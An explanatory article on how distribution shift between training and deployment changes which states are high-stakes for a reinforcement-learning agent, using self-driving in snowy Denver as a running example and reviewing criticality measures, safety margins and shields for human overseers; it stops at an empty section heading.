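# How distribution shift changes which states are high-stakes for an AI agent

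## States, policies and the difference between training and deployment

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting its behaviour towards higher scores. The agent learns in one range of situations and then works in another, and researchers call this difference distribution shift. The shift can make the agent's past performance a poor guide to its future performance. The danger is greatest in high-stakes states, where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome, because training may include very few of them.

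Winter driving is an example. On 1 September 2026 Waymo opened public robotaxi rides with nobody at the wheel in Denver, its fourteenth driverless city by the count in Prentzel's *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026). TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* puts Denver's snowfall at about 56 inches a year (47 by the 30-year normal at the airport), against under five in Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, a ratio of less than one to a thousand. Waymo had hoped to add to its snowy miles in Denver, but Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* reported in March 2026 that the city had just had its warmest winter in decades.

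The mileage ratio probably overstates how unfamiliar ice is to the system, since Waymo also practises loss of traction on closed courses and rehearses winter conditions in simulation. When TNW reported the launch, the company had not said whether its cars would drive through snow or stop somewhere safe. In a simpler, imaginary case, a driving agent learns in a city where one trip in a thousand is on ice, and then runs in a city where one trip in ten is. Ice is more common in the second city, but it affects driving the same way in both. Stopping distances in icy or snowy weather can be ten times greater than on dry roads, according to The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, part of Britain's official guide for road users.

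### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, and each state s contains everything about the agent's situation that affects what happens next. For the car, that includes its speed, the positions of other road users and the grip of the road. In each state the agent takes an action a, such as braking, and the transition dynamics p(s'|s,a) give the probability of each possible next state s'. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that, given s and a, earlier history doesn't help predict s'. Each step also yields a reward r, a number that scores what happened. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

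A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return G is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. Estimating either quantity for a fixed policy is called policy evaluation (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*). The advantage A^π(s,a) is Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), or how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. If the state value on the approach to an icy bend is 40 and the action value of braking hard there is 10, braking hard has an advantage of −30.

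Real agents rarely have direct access to the state. The car's policy has to choose an action based on an observation o, which consists of camera images and radar and lidar returns.

### Occupancy: how often the agent is in each state

V and Q look forward from a given state and carry no information about how often the agent gets there. For that, the theory uses discounted occupancy:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

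The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and adds up the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at each step, giving less weight to later steps. The factor 1 − γ makes the values of d(s,a) add up to 1 across all state-action pairs. At any one step the probabilities of all the pairs add up to 1, so without the factor the total would be 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the proof line by line. Equivalently, if the trip ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, d(s,a) is the probability that it ends just after the car takes action a in state s.

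Occupancy and reward together determine how good a policy is. Write r(s,a) for the expected reward of a state-action pair, and J(π) for the policy's value, its expected return from the start of an episode (one complete run, such as a trip). Then

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a)

J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) r(s,a)

Swapping the order of the sums groups the rewards by state-action pair instead of by time step, and the inner sum is then d(s,a)/(1 − γ) by definition. So a policy's value is its occupancy-weighted mean reward divided by 1 − γ. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) writes the return as above, while *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the value by 1 − γ, which makes it equal to the mean reward.

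Invented numbers for the two cities show why this matters. Suppose that γ = 0.99, that the road surface stays the same throughout a trip, and that the policy earns an average of 1 per step on dry roads and −4 on ice, where it tends to skid. In the training city, icy states have an occupancy of 0.001, so the mean reward is 0.999 − 0.004 = 0.995 and the policy's value is 99.5. In the icier city, their occupancy is 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the value is 50. A better policy that earns 1 per step on either surface has a value of 100 in both cities. The gap between the two policies is therefore 0.5 in training, which is easy to lose in noise, and 50 in deployment.

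### Five sources of shift

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, define distribution shift in general as a difference between the training and test distributions, and add that in reinforcement learning it can lower expected returns. That leaves open which distribution has changed. Some researchers compare trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions), others the states an agent visits, others logged data with live data, all under the same name. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to clear this up by starting from one step of interaction and factoring its probability:

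p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s'|s,a) p(r|s,a,s')

Each factor belongs to a mechanism that can change independently of the others. Only the first state of an episode has its own mechanism; the dynamics produce every later state.

When the initial-state distribution shifts, episodes start in different places or conditions. For example, more of the car's trips may begin on frozen streets.

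In an observation-mechanism shift, the same state produces different observations. For example, snow, ice and slush can stick to a car's sensor housings and degrade the sensors' readings, as the engineer Frances Zhu told Westword. The policy then receives different data from the same street.

Policy implementation is the least obvious of the five. Even when the learned parameters stay fixed, a change in the hardware or software that runs them can change the probabilities of the actions. For example, developers who train large language models by reinforcement learning commonly use one program to generate text and another to compute the updates. Both programs load the same parameters, but according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they assign different probabilities to the same token (a word or piece of a word) because they differ in numerical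 precision, the order of additions and low-level code. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference is small on average but can reach 1.0, the maximum possible, for a few extreme tokens. Parameters tuned under one program may not be the best ones for the other, a problem that *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls the "deployment gap".

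A slippery road also changes the transition dynamics, because the same turn of the wheel moves the car differently. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) describes lane-keeping controllers that were validated in a driving simulator with the friction between tyre and road set to 0.5 to imitate ice or packed snow.

A reward-mechanism shift changes the score for the same event. In one experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. Before the shift, the agent lost 0.0001 points for each move and 10 for hitting an obstacle, and gained 10 for reaching the target. After the shift, these values were 0.1, 1 and 1. A collision went from being as bad as 100,000 moves to being as bad as ten, so a cautious detour that used to barely lower the score now lowered it significantly.

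The scheme is ambiguous because the classification depends partly on how the modeller describes the state. Ice, for example, has appeared under two headings. If the state includes the road's grip, an icier city changes how often certain states occur but not the dynamics. If the modeller treats friction as a constant of the environment and leaves it out of the state, the same weather changes the dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues use both conventions. They class weather that is fixed at the start of a simulated drive as an initial-state shift, and altered friction coefficients in a robot experiment as a dynamics shift.

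### Sources and observed effects

A change in the states an agent visits is not on the list of five. Wibowo and colleagues treat it as an observed effect, along with changes in trajectories, returns and success rates. The reason is visible in the equation that occupancy obeys. Writing d(s') for the total occupancy of a state over all actions,

d(s') = (1 − γ) p(s₀ = s') + γ Σₛ,ₐ d(s) π(a|s) p(s'|s,a)

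The agent is in s' either because the episode started there or because an earlier state and action led there. The equation includes starting conditions, action probabilities and dynamics, and a fault in the observations affects occupancy by changing the action probabilities. A change in any of these could explain why a car has begun to spend more time on icy roads. Rewards do not appear in the equation, so a reward shift changes a fixed policy's return but not its occupancy.

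Inferring the source of a shift from its effects is an open problem, and Wibowo and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. At first, the agent starts on the left of a scene in 70 per cent of episodes, and an accurate camera shows its position. Later, it starts on the left in only 30 per cent, but the camera image is mirrored. The starting images therefore show the agent on the left 70 per cent of the time in both periods, and anyone monitoring only the images will not notice the change until the agent moves and appears to go in the wrong direction.

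Wibowo and colleagues' definition also excludes cases where an agent visits new states because it has learned a new policy, while the mechanisms of its environment stay the same. Work on learning from logged data usually counts these cases as distribution shift. The wider usage is more helpful for predicting deployment from old data, since the data are equally unrepresentative whether the environment or the policy has changed. In this wider sense, distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of interactions in training and the one at deployment.

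The source of a shift still matters a good deal for testing, because an agent that copes with one kind of shift may fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues cite benchmark results for a simulated running robot that scored 5,751 under normal conditions, 901 with random noise in its observations and 3,790 with noise of the same nominal size in its actions. They point out that equal noise levels need not be equally severe disturbances. Results can also differ widely within a single source. A driving agent trained with a method called SVEA scored about 90 in training, 98 under mildly different weather and 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts, though both shifts count as changes to the initial state.

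Existing tests seem to cover some kinds of shift poorly. Wibowo and colleagues mapped eleven published studies of robustness and adaptation, and none tested a shift in the observation mechanism or in policy implementation. They chose the studies as illustrations, so this does not show that the wider literature lacks such tests, and the noisy-observation result above comes from one. Wibowo and colleagues tested both shifts in their own grid experiments. Displacing the agent's field of view by one cell cut the mean success rate of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, from 0.958 to 0.440, even though the agent kept learning. Rounding the numbers it uses to choose actions cut the rate only to 0.867.

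### Covariate shift

Much of the later theory relies on covariate shift, an older and narrower concept from statistics. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and deployment, but the distribution of outcomes given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits Shimodaira with introducing the idea in 2000. For an agent, the natural input is a state-action pair, and the outcome is the next state and the reward.

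The imaginary driving case fits this description as long as the input includes the road's grip. Braking on ice then has the same consequences in both cities, and the icy trips in the training data, though few, are accurate evidence about the many to come. If the input leaves out grip, the case no longer fits. Zhu told Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors", so a frozen road and a wet one may give the car much the same observation. That observation precedes a skid more often in the icier city, so p(y|x) has changed as well, and the old records understate the danger of braking late.

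Anyone who deploys an agent under such conditions has to ask which states will matter after the shift, and whether an overseer can find that out beforehand. The shift can change how often a state occurs, how much depends on the agent's choice there, or both. The overseer is the person who decides whether to deploy the agent or when to step in while it runs.

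## What makes a state high-stakes

On an empty highway, a self-driving car can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift within its lane without changing how the trip ends. If the car directly in front slams on its brakes, the self-driving car has to slow down at once. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) use this contrast to explain high-stakes states, which they call critical states. They showed these states to people to help them judge when to trust a policy.

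Measuring how much the choice of action matters requires comparing the agent's action with an alternative, which could be the worst action, the second best, a random one, or another the agent might plausibly have taken. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) identifies eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states and finds that their definitions of a critical state vary. Some use the term for the states that most affected the agent's training, where the next action may not matter much.

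### Policy entropy

Huang and colleagues give two formal definitions. The first needs only the policy's action probabilities. A state is critical if

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t

where t is a threshold that the user picks. H is the policy's entropy in that state, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. With four actions, the entropy is 1.39 if all four are equally likely, 0.17 if one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, and 0 if the policy always takes the same one. The reasoning is that a policy with a strong preference for one action probably has it because the others are bad.

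This reasoning fails for a near-deterministic policy. Ordinary training rewards an agent only for its return, so the agent has no incentive to vary its behaviour where the choice doesn't matter, and it may settle on one action in each state. Its entropy is then low everywhere, so even the empty highway counts as critical. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus of αH(π(·|s)) to the reward at each step. An agent trained this way does best by acting randomly except where randomness would greatly reduce its return. Even so, they found entropy the less reliable of their two definitions, because a policy can earn the bonus without varying the agent's actual behaviour. If the environment clips steering commands to a fixed range, for example, a policy can spread its probability over many commands that all produce the same turn.

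Work on language-model agents has found the opposite pattern. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. They took 294 states from 70 tasks, resampled the agent's action in each state, let the agent finish without further randomness, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. The deviation was close to zero in more than half of the states and above 0.4 in about a tenth. The states with high deviations had higher entropy than the rest. *DiVeR* (2026) relies on a similar pattern in robots, treating a state as decision-critical when the policy's sampled actions differ widely, as they may just before a grasp.

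These results and those of Huang and colleagues are compatible because the two groups measure different things. Shen and colleagues draw the alternative actions from the agent's own policy. If a car always brakes behind a braking car, that state scores zero, however deadly the other actions would be. Their measure identifies states where the agent's indecision affects the result, which is useful for deciding where to concentrate training. It is less useful to an overseer, who also has to worry about states where the agent is confidently wrong. Low entropy has the opposite fault, because it misses dangerous states where the agent is undecided.

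### Gaps between action values

The second definition in Huang and colleagues compares the best action with a random one. A state is critical if

maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s,a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions. (In their equations, the agent takes the highest-valued action at every later step, which is the same as following π only if π always does so.) This version works for a near-deterministic policy, since it depends on how much the actions differ in value and not on how often the policy takes them.

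Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the best action with the worst:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

In driving, for example, which turning to take in a city is unimportant if the next one leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a highway exit can cause a long delay. Saulières traces this notion of state importance, the highest action value minus the lowest, to work by Clouse in 1996. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a later variant that subtracts the second-highest action value instead.

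The choice among these formulas can change the ranking of states. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, invented two states to show this for variance, another common measure. Each state has 21 actions. In state A, one action is worth 100 and the other twenty are worth −100. In state B, the actions are worth −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100. The other measures are easy to work out for the same numbers:

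| Measure | State A | State B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best minus mean | 190.5 | 100 |
| Best minus worst | 200 | 200 |
| Best minus second best | 200 | 10 |
| Variance | 1,814 | 3,667 |

A random mistake is nearly always disastrous in state A and often mild in state B. The difference in value between the best and worst actions is the same in both states, and the variance of the action values wrongly ranks B as higher-stakes. The difference between the best and second-best actions ranks them correctly here, but it would be zero in a state with two equally good actions and nineteen terrible ones.

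For an overseer, the most useful comparison is between a random action and what the agent would actually do. The action gap measures this:

g(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q^π(s,a)

The first term is the state value V^π(s). If the policy always takes the highest-value action, the action gap equals best minus mean. If the policy is bad, the action gap can be near zero or even negative in a state where the choice matters a lot. Suppose that on an icy bend, braking gently has a value of 40 and each of three other actions has a value of 10. A policy that brakes gently has an action gap of 40 − 17.5 = 22.5, while a policy that always takes one of the other actions has a gap of −7.5 because it would do better by acting at random.

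Some definitions intended for training depend on the policy by design. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where adjusting the policy would improve performance most. In a key-fetching task, one state became critical only because the initial policy was imperfect there. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which concerns agents that use software tools over many turns, sets three conditions for a critical state. The best action must beat the average action of a reference policy by a set margin. The current policy's actions must vary in value, since otherwise there is nothing to learn from. A label that captures everything about the action that affects the final result must also be available within a few turns.

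All these formulas depend on action values, which in practice are the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir point out that a weak agent may therefore fail to recognise states that people would consider important. They also warn that the worst action may be a poor basis for comparison when there are many actions, because no agent would ever consider it.

### HIGHLIGHTS and StateMask

HIGHLIGHTS uses the best-minus-worst score to make a video summary of an agent. It runs the agent in simulation, scores every state and keeps the highest-scoring ones, each with the moments before and after it. In Amir and Amir's experiments with the game Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm drew on 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each. Important states often resemble one another, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one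 only if the new state scores higher.

Amir and Amir asked 40 people to pick the better of two agents from such clips. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents, but it was significant for all three after Amir and Amir added data from a second experiment. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the approach beyond value differences, which it associates with an agent's best performance, because people also need to understand an agent's limitations.

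StateMask does without action values altogether. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second neural network, the mask, alongside a finished agent whose policy stays fixed. In each state the mask outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random different action takes its place. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

|η(π) − η(π̄)|

where η is the expected total reward, π̄ is the original agent and π is the agent with the mask. A mask that never interfered would achieve a difference of zero, so a further constraint makes it randomise at least a set share of actions. The mask therefore has to find states where random actions do no harm, and the states where it leaves the agent alone count as critical. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the mask left the agent alone when the ball was approaching its paddle and randomised its actions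 when the ball was flying away.

Across ten games, the masked agents' total reward differed from the original agents' by 5 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most. Cheng and colleagues used several methods to pick the most critical stretch of each episode, forced the agent to act randomly there and measured how much the final reward changed. Random actions in the stretches that StateMask picked changed the reward most in all ten games, ahead of methods that used state values or the best-minus-mean gap. The test suits StateMask rather well, since the mask is also trained on random actions, but random actions are a reasonable stand-in for mistakes.

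The mask preserves only the total reward, so it can miss important states. If a random action would help in one state and hurt by the same amount in another, the mask can randomise both without changing the total, and both states then look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The method also needs a simulator wherever random actions would be unsafe.

### True criticality

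An action value assumes that the agent returns to its policy after one action, so the gaps between action values miss states where one error is harmless but several in a row are fatal. Suppose a car is on a wide, icy road with a drop on one side. Five wrong turns of the wheel in a row would send it over the edge, but the policy can recover from one, so every action has nearly the same value and the action gap is close to zero.

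Grushin and colleagues handle this case by allowing for several random actions in a row. They define the true criticality of a moment t as

c(t,n;π) = E_π[R] − E_π′(t,n)[R]

where R is the return from t onwards. The policy π′(t,n) acts uniformly at random for n steps, starting at t, and then goes back to following π. With n = 1, true criticality is the action gap. On the icy road, c(t,1) is close to zero and c(t,5) is large. The result is in units of reward, so an overseer can compare it with a loss they would be willing to accept, such as one point in Pong.

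Computing this exactly would mean averaging over every possible sequence of n actions, so Grushin and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

1. Run the agent up to moment t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent continue for h steps and add up its discounted reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, give control back to the agent and add up the discounted reward over the same h steps. Repeat this many times with fresh random actions.
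4. Subtract the average reward in step 3 from the reward in step 2.

With a discount factor of 0.99, they set h to 459, because rewards further ahead have less than 1 per cent of their original weight. They repeated step 3 at least ten times, and until they were 95 per cent confident that the average was within 0.2 of the true value.

The method needs a simulator that can be reset. If the simulator cannot save its state in the middle of an episode, the user can restart it and replay the same actions, but only if the same actions always lead to the same states. If the environment is random, the simulator must be able to save its state, and step 2 also needs repeating. The method does not work where neither condition holds, such as on a real street, where the state cannot be saved and the same actions can lead to different states.

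Random actions are a crude model of error. With four actions to choose from, a random choice matches the policy's own a quarter of the time, so n random actions contain fewer than n mistakes on average. Real mistakes also tend to be systematic rather than random. An alternative is to use the action the agent rates worst, but Grushin, Woods and colleagues decided against this in their earlier paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), because a policy may not detect its own flaws. The action the agent rates worst might be a good one.

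### Proxy metrics and safety margins

Simulating hundreds of futures takes too long while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues pair true criticality with a proxy, a number that is quick to compute from the current observation. They tested two kinds of agent. For APE-X, which learns action values, the proxy is the highest value minus the lowest, as in HIGHLIGHTS. For A3C, which outputs action probabilities, it is the highest log probability minus the lowest.

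Neither proxy predicts true criticality well. Many moments with high proxy values were harmless, and in Pong the A3C agent's proxy seemed to underestimate the importance of a range of situations. Grushin and colleagues therefore use the proxy only to look up a cautious upper bound on true criticality. For each agent and game, they ran 1,000 simulated episodes and picked one moment from each. They chose half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the full range of proxy values, since high values are rare. At each moment they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. After smoothing the results, they found, for every proxy value p and every n, a level b(p,n) that true criticality exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time.

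The safety margin is the largest n for which b(p,n), and the bound for every smaller n tested, stays within a tolerance ζ that the user chooses. If ζ is 1 and the margin is 4, then in about 95 per cent of moments with that proxy value, four random actions would reduce the expected return by no more than 1. The smaller values of n must be checked too because more random actions don't always do more damage. In Pong, 32 random actions sometimes did less damage than 16, partly because the APE-X agent could fail to recover after the random actions ended and lose a second point.

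Once the table exists, looking up a margin is almost instant. The bounds were reasonably reliable on 200 moments not used for calibration: for every agent, game and n, true criticality stayed within its bound at least 93 per cent of the time. The calibration is weakest where the proxy is highest. Grushin and colleagues removed the 5 per cent of samples with the highest proxy values because they were too sparse to give reliable bounds, so an agent can encounter proxy values above the table's range.

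Margins shrank as the agents approached failure in Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. With a tolerance of 1, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over whole episodes and 2.5 one step before its ship was destroyed. Just before 47 per cent of this agent's losses, the proxy was among the highest 5 per cent of all its values, which correspond to the lowest margins. For the APE-X agent, the figure was 22 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if the proxy were unrelated to losses, so the proxy was informative for both agents.

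Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors. The experiment doesn't establish that, because nobody supervised the agent. To prevent a loss, a person would have had to notice the warning, know a better action and take it in time. One step before destruction, there may have been no action that could save the ship. The estimate also doesn't account for false alarms. Episodes in these games often last thousands of steps, and in an episode of 2,000 steps the top 5 per cent would be about 100 steps, nearly all of them with no loss immediately afterwards. The margin was not especially low for 53 per cent of the losses.

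When the agent's own action destroys its ship, true criticality is low, because a random action would do little worse and might do better. A perfect estimate of true criticality would therefore miss many of these losses. Grushin and colleagues argue that the proxy still works because the agent learned a strong preference for the fatal action in similar situations where it was the right one. The 47 per cent therefore reflects the agent's confidence more than what was at stake. They suggest looking for a definition of true criticality that avoids the mismatch.

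All these margins also depend on the simulated episodes that produced them. Grushin and colleagues list the transfer of margins from a simulator to the real world as future work. Until someone tests it, we can't assume that a margin of 4 in the simulator will also be 4 on the road.

### Rare, novel, uncertain, salient and irreversible states

Rarity and novelty are easy to confuse with high stakes. A state is rare if the agent is seldom in it. A self-driving car may hardly ever meet a parade float parked at the kerb, but little depends on how it drives past. Pedestrian crossings are common and high-stakes. Novelty is how much a state differs from the agent's training data. A bus in an unfamiliar colour is novel, but the right response to it is the same as for any other bus.

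Uncertainty can mean that the agent has no clear preference among actions or that its estimates of their values are unreliable. An agent may have no preference between two lanes because both are equally good, in which case the choice between them matters little. In Shen and colleagues' search agents, uncertainty about the action, measured by entropy, was loosely associated with high stakes. The effect size (a Cliff's delta of 0.42) means that a randomly chosen high-criticality state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen low-criticality state about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if entropy and criticality were unrelated.

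How noticeable something is to a person is also a poor guide to whether a state is high-stakes. A driver can safely ignore a flashing billboard but may fail to see black ice, which can cause a crash. A choice can also be irreversible without being high-stakes, as when two one-way streets lead to the same place in the same time. Missing a highway exit is reversible, since the car can turn round at the next one, but the detour may take a long time.

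### Stakes as reward and stakes as harm

So far, the outcome has been the agent's reward. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the probability of harm instead. Their work concerns shields, programs that block an agent's actions when they are too risky. A shield needs a model of the environment and a safety rule, such as "never collide with another vehicle". The risk of an action is the probability that the agent will break the rule within h steps:

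risk(s,a,h) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) risk(s′,h−1)

The term risk(s′,h−1) is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy could achieve from the next state. An action's risk therefore assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards, whereas Q^π assumes that the agent carries on as usual. The user sets a threshold ε for acceptable risk, and every state gets one of four labels:

| Label | Condition |
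| --- | --- |
| Safe | Every action has a risk of at most ε |
| Critical | Some actions have a risk of at most ε and others exceed it |
| Dangerous | The agent has not broken the rule, but every action's risk exceeds ε |
| Unsafe | The agent has already broken the rule |

In one experiment, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it and has a 5 per cent chance of slipping in the wrong direction on each move. From one square, moving north carries at least an 8 per cent risk of falling into a hole, even if the agent makes the safest possible moves afterwards. The shield blocks the move because this risk is above the 7.5 per cent threshold.

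The labels help when the gap measures cannot distinguish a dangerous state from a safe one. If a car is already sliding towards a barrier and neither steering nor braking has any effect, all its actions have the same value, so the action gap, best minus worst and true criticality are all zero. StateMask could randomise the car's actions without affecting the outcome. Entropy might be high or low, depending on what the agent learned in training. By the definition used here, the zeros are correct, because the car's choice makes no difference. The high-stakes decision came earlier, when the car could still slow down. But an overseer who sees only a score of zero cannot tell this state from the empty highway. Rieder and colleagues label it "dangerous". An overseer may also have options that the agent lacks, such as warning people near the barrier.

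The choice of action can still matter greatly in a dangerous state. If ε is 5 per cent and the only two actions have risks of 10 and 90 per cent, the state is dangerous, but the first action is much safer and is the only one the shield allows. If the risks are 4 and 6 per cent, the state is critical, although the choice makes little difference. The labels show only which side of the threshold each action falls on, not how far apart the risks are, so an overseer who wants to rank states should look at the risks themselves.

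A reward and a safety rule can mark different states as high-stakes. In Rieder and colleagues' highway experiment, the agent earns a bonus for driving in the leftmost lane. On an open road, the choice of lane changes the reward, so the action gap may be sizeable in a state that the shield correctly labels safe. The opposite error, a zero action gap in a dangerous state, is worse. Suppose a car's reward covers speed and collisions but not cyclists forced off the road. Passing a cyclist closely and passing at a distance then have the same value, so the action gap is zero. StateMask and true criticality miss the harm too, because both are computed from simulations that add up the same incomplete reward. A shield would catch it only if both the safety rule and the model of the environment included cyclists.

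### Important moments and important kinds of state

Amir and Amir choose which states to show people by considering separately how much a different action would matter and how often the state occurs. Their algorithm ranks states by the first factor, but they add that a summary should also convey how likely each state is, so that viewers don't give striking events too much or too little weight. "Important" can therefore mean that the action gap is large, or that it is large after multiplying by how often the state occurs. Later sections call this product expected stakes. Suppose the gap is 30 on icy bends, which take up 0.1 per cent of driving time, and 1 in dense traffic, which takes up 30 per cent. The bends rank first by gap, 30 to 1, but the traffic ranks first by expected stakes, 0.3 to 0.03. A person ready to take the wheel needs the ranking by gap, because it shows where a single decision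 matters most. Expected stakes are a better guide for predicting the total loss from occasional random errors over a year of trips.

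## How a shift changes which states are high-stakes

The case for multiplying a state's occupancy by its action gap rests on the performance-difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The lemma gives the exact difference in value between any two policies in the same environment.

### The performance-difference lemma

For any policies π and π′,

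J(π′) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ d^π′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A^π(s,a)

In words, let π′ run, and at each step note how much better or worse its action is than the average behaviour of π in that state. The mean of these advantages over the states that π′ visits, divided by 1 − γ, is the whole difference in value. Kakade and Langford multiply all their values by 1 − γ, but the lemma has the same form in ordinary units. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof in those units. When π′ generates the trajectory, the expected advantage at step t is

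E[A^π(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ)]

When we multiply both sides by γᵗ and sum over all t, every state value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The right-hand side becomes the expected return of π′ minus V^π(s₀). The left-hand side is the discounted sum of advantages, which equals the right-hand side of the lemma by the definition of occupancy.

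Now let the second policy be the agent itself with occasional errors. At each step it takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise follows π:

π_ε(a|s) = (1 − ε) π(a|s) + ε/|A|

The advantages of π average to zero under π's own action probabilities, so only the random part contributes:

Σₐ π_ε(a|s) A^π(s,a) = ε [(1/|A|) Σₐ Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)] = −ε g(s)

Substituting this into the lemma gives the loss from the errors:

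J(π) − J(π_ε) = (ε/(1 − γ)) Σₛ d^π_ε(s) g(s)

This is still exact, but it uses the occupancy of the agent that makes errors. When ε is small, the errors hardly change where the agent spends its time, so d^π can replace d^π_ε at a cost of order ε²:

J(π) − J(π_ε) ≈ (ε/(1 − γ)) Σₛ d^π(s) g(s)

To first order, then, each state adds to the loss in proportion to d(s) × g(s), which is its expected stakes.

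### Corridor, crossing and ramp

A delivery robot might spend its time in three states: a corridor, a road crossing and an icy ramp. In deployment, many more of its trips start at an entrance with an icy ramp.

| State | Action gap | Occupancy in training | Expected stakes in training | Occupancy at deployment | Expected stakes at deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 (14%) | 0.60 | 0.06 (0.3%) |
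| Crossing | 2 | 0.199 | 0.398 (69%) | 0.20 | 0.40 (2%) |
| Icy ramp | 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 (17%) | 0.20 | 20 (98%) |
| Total | | 1 | 0.578 | 1 | 20.46 |

No action gap has changed, and the crossing is about as risky as before. Its share of the expected stakes falls from 69 per cent to 2 because the total is now 35 times as high, while the ramp's share rises from 17 per cent to 98. With γ = 0.99 and one random action in every 10,000 steps, the expected loss rises from about 0.006 to about 0.20.

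Ranking the states by action gap alone would have put the ramp first all along. But this would have required a good estimate of the gap, and only about ten of 10,000 training steps are on the ramp.

The first-order formula is accurate only when the error rate is small compared with 1 − γ, because a second error within the agent's effective horizon can do more damage than the first. For the robot, Kakade and Langford's bound on this effect allows the sum of expected stakes to be too low by up to about 2 at one error in 10,000 steps, and by up to about 18 at one in 1,000. A gap of 2 is tolerable against the deployment total of 20.46 but large against the training total of 0.578, although the bound assumes the worst case and the real gap may be much smaller. The approximation fails on the wide icy road, where one wrong turn is harmless and five are fatal. The expected stakes there are close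 to zero, and the danger enters the exact formula only because repeated errors take the car to places it would otherwise never reach.

A uniform error rate is also a simplification. If the error rate ε(s) varies between states, the sum becomes Σₛ d(s) ε(s) g(s). A robot that has spent a thousandth of its training on the ramp probably errs more often there. If it errs ten times as often on the ramp as elsewhere, the ramp already accounts for about 68 per cent of the loss in training.

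### What each source of shift changes

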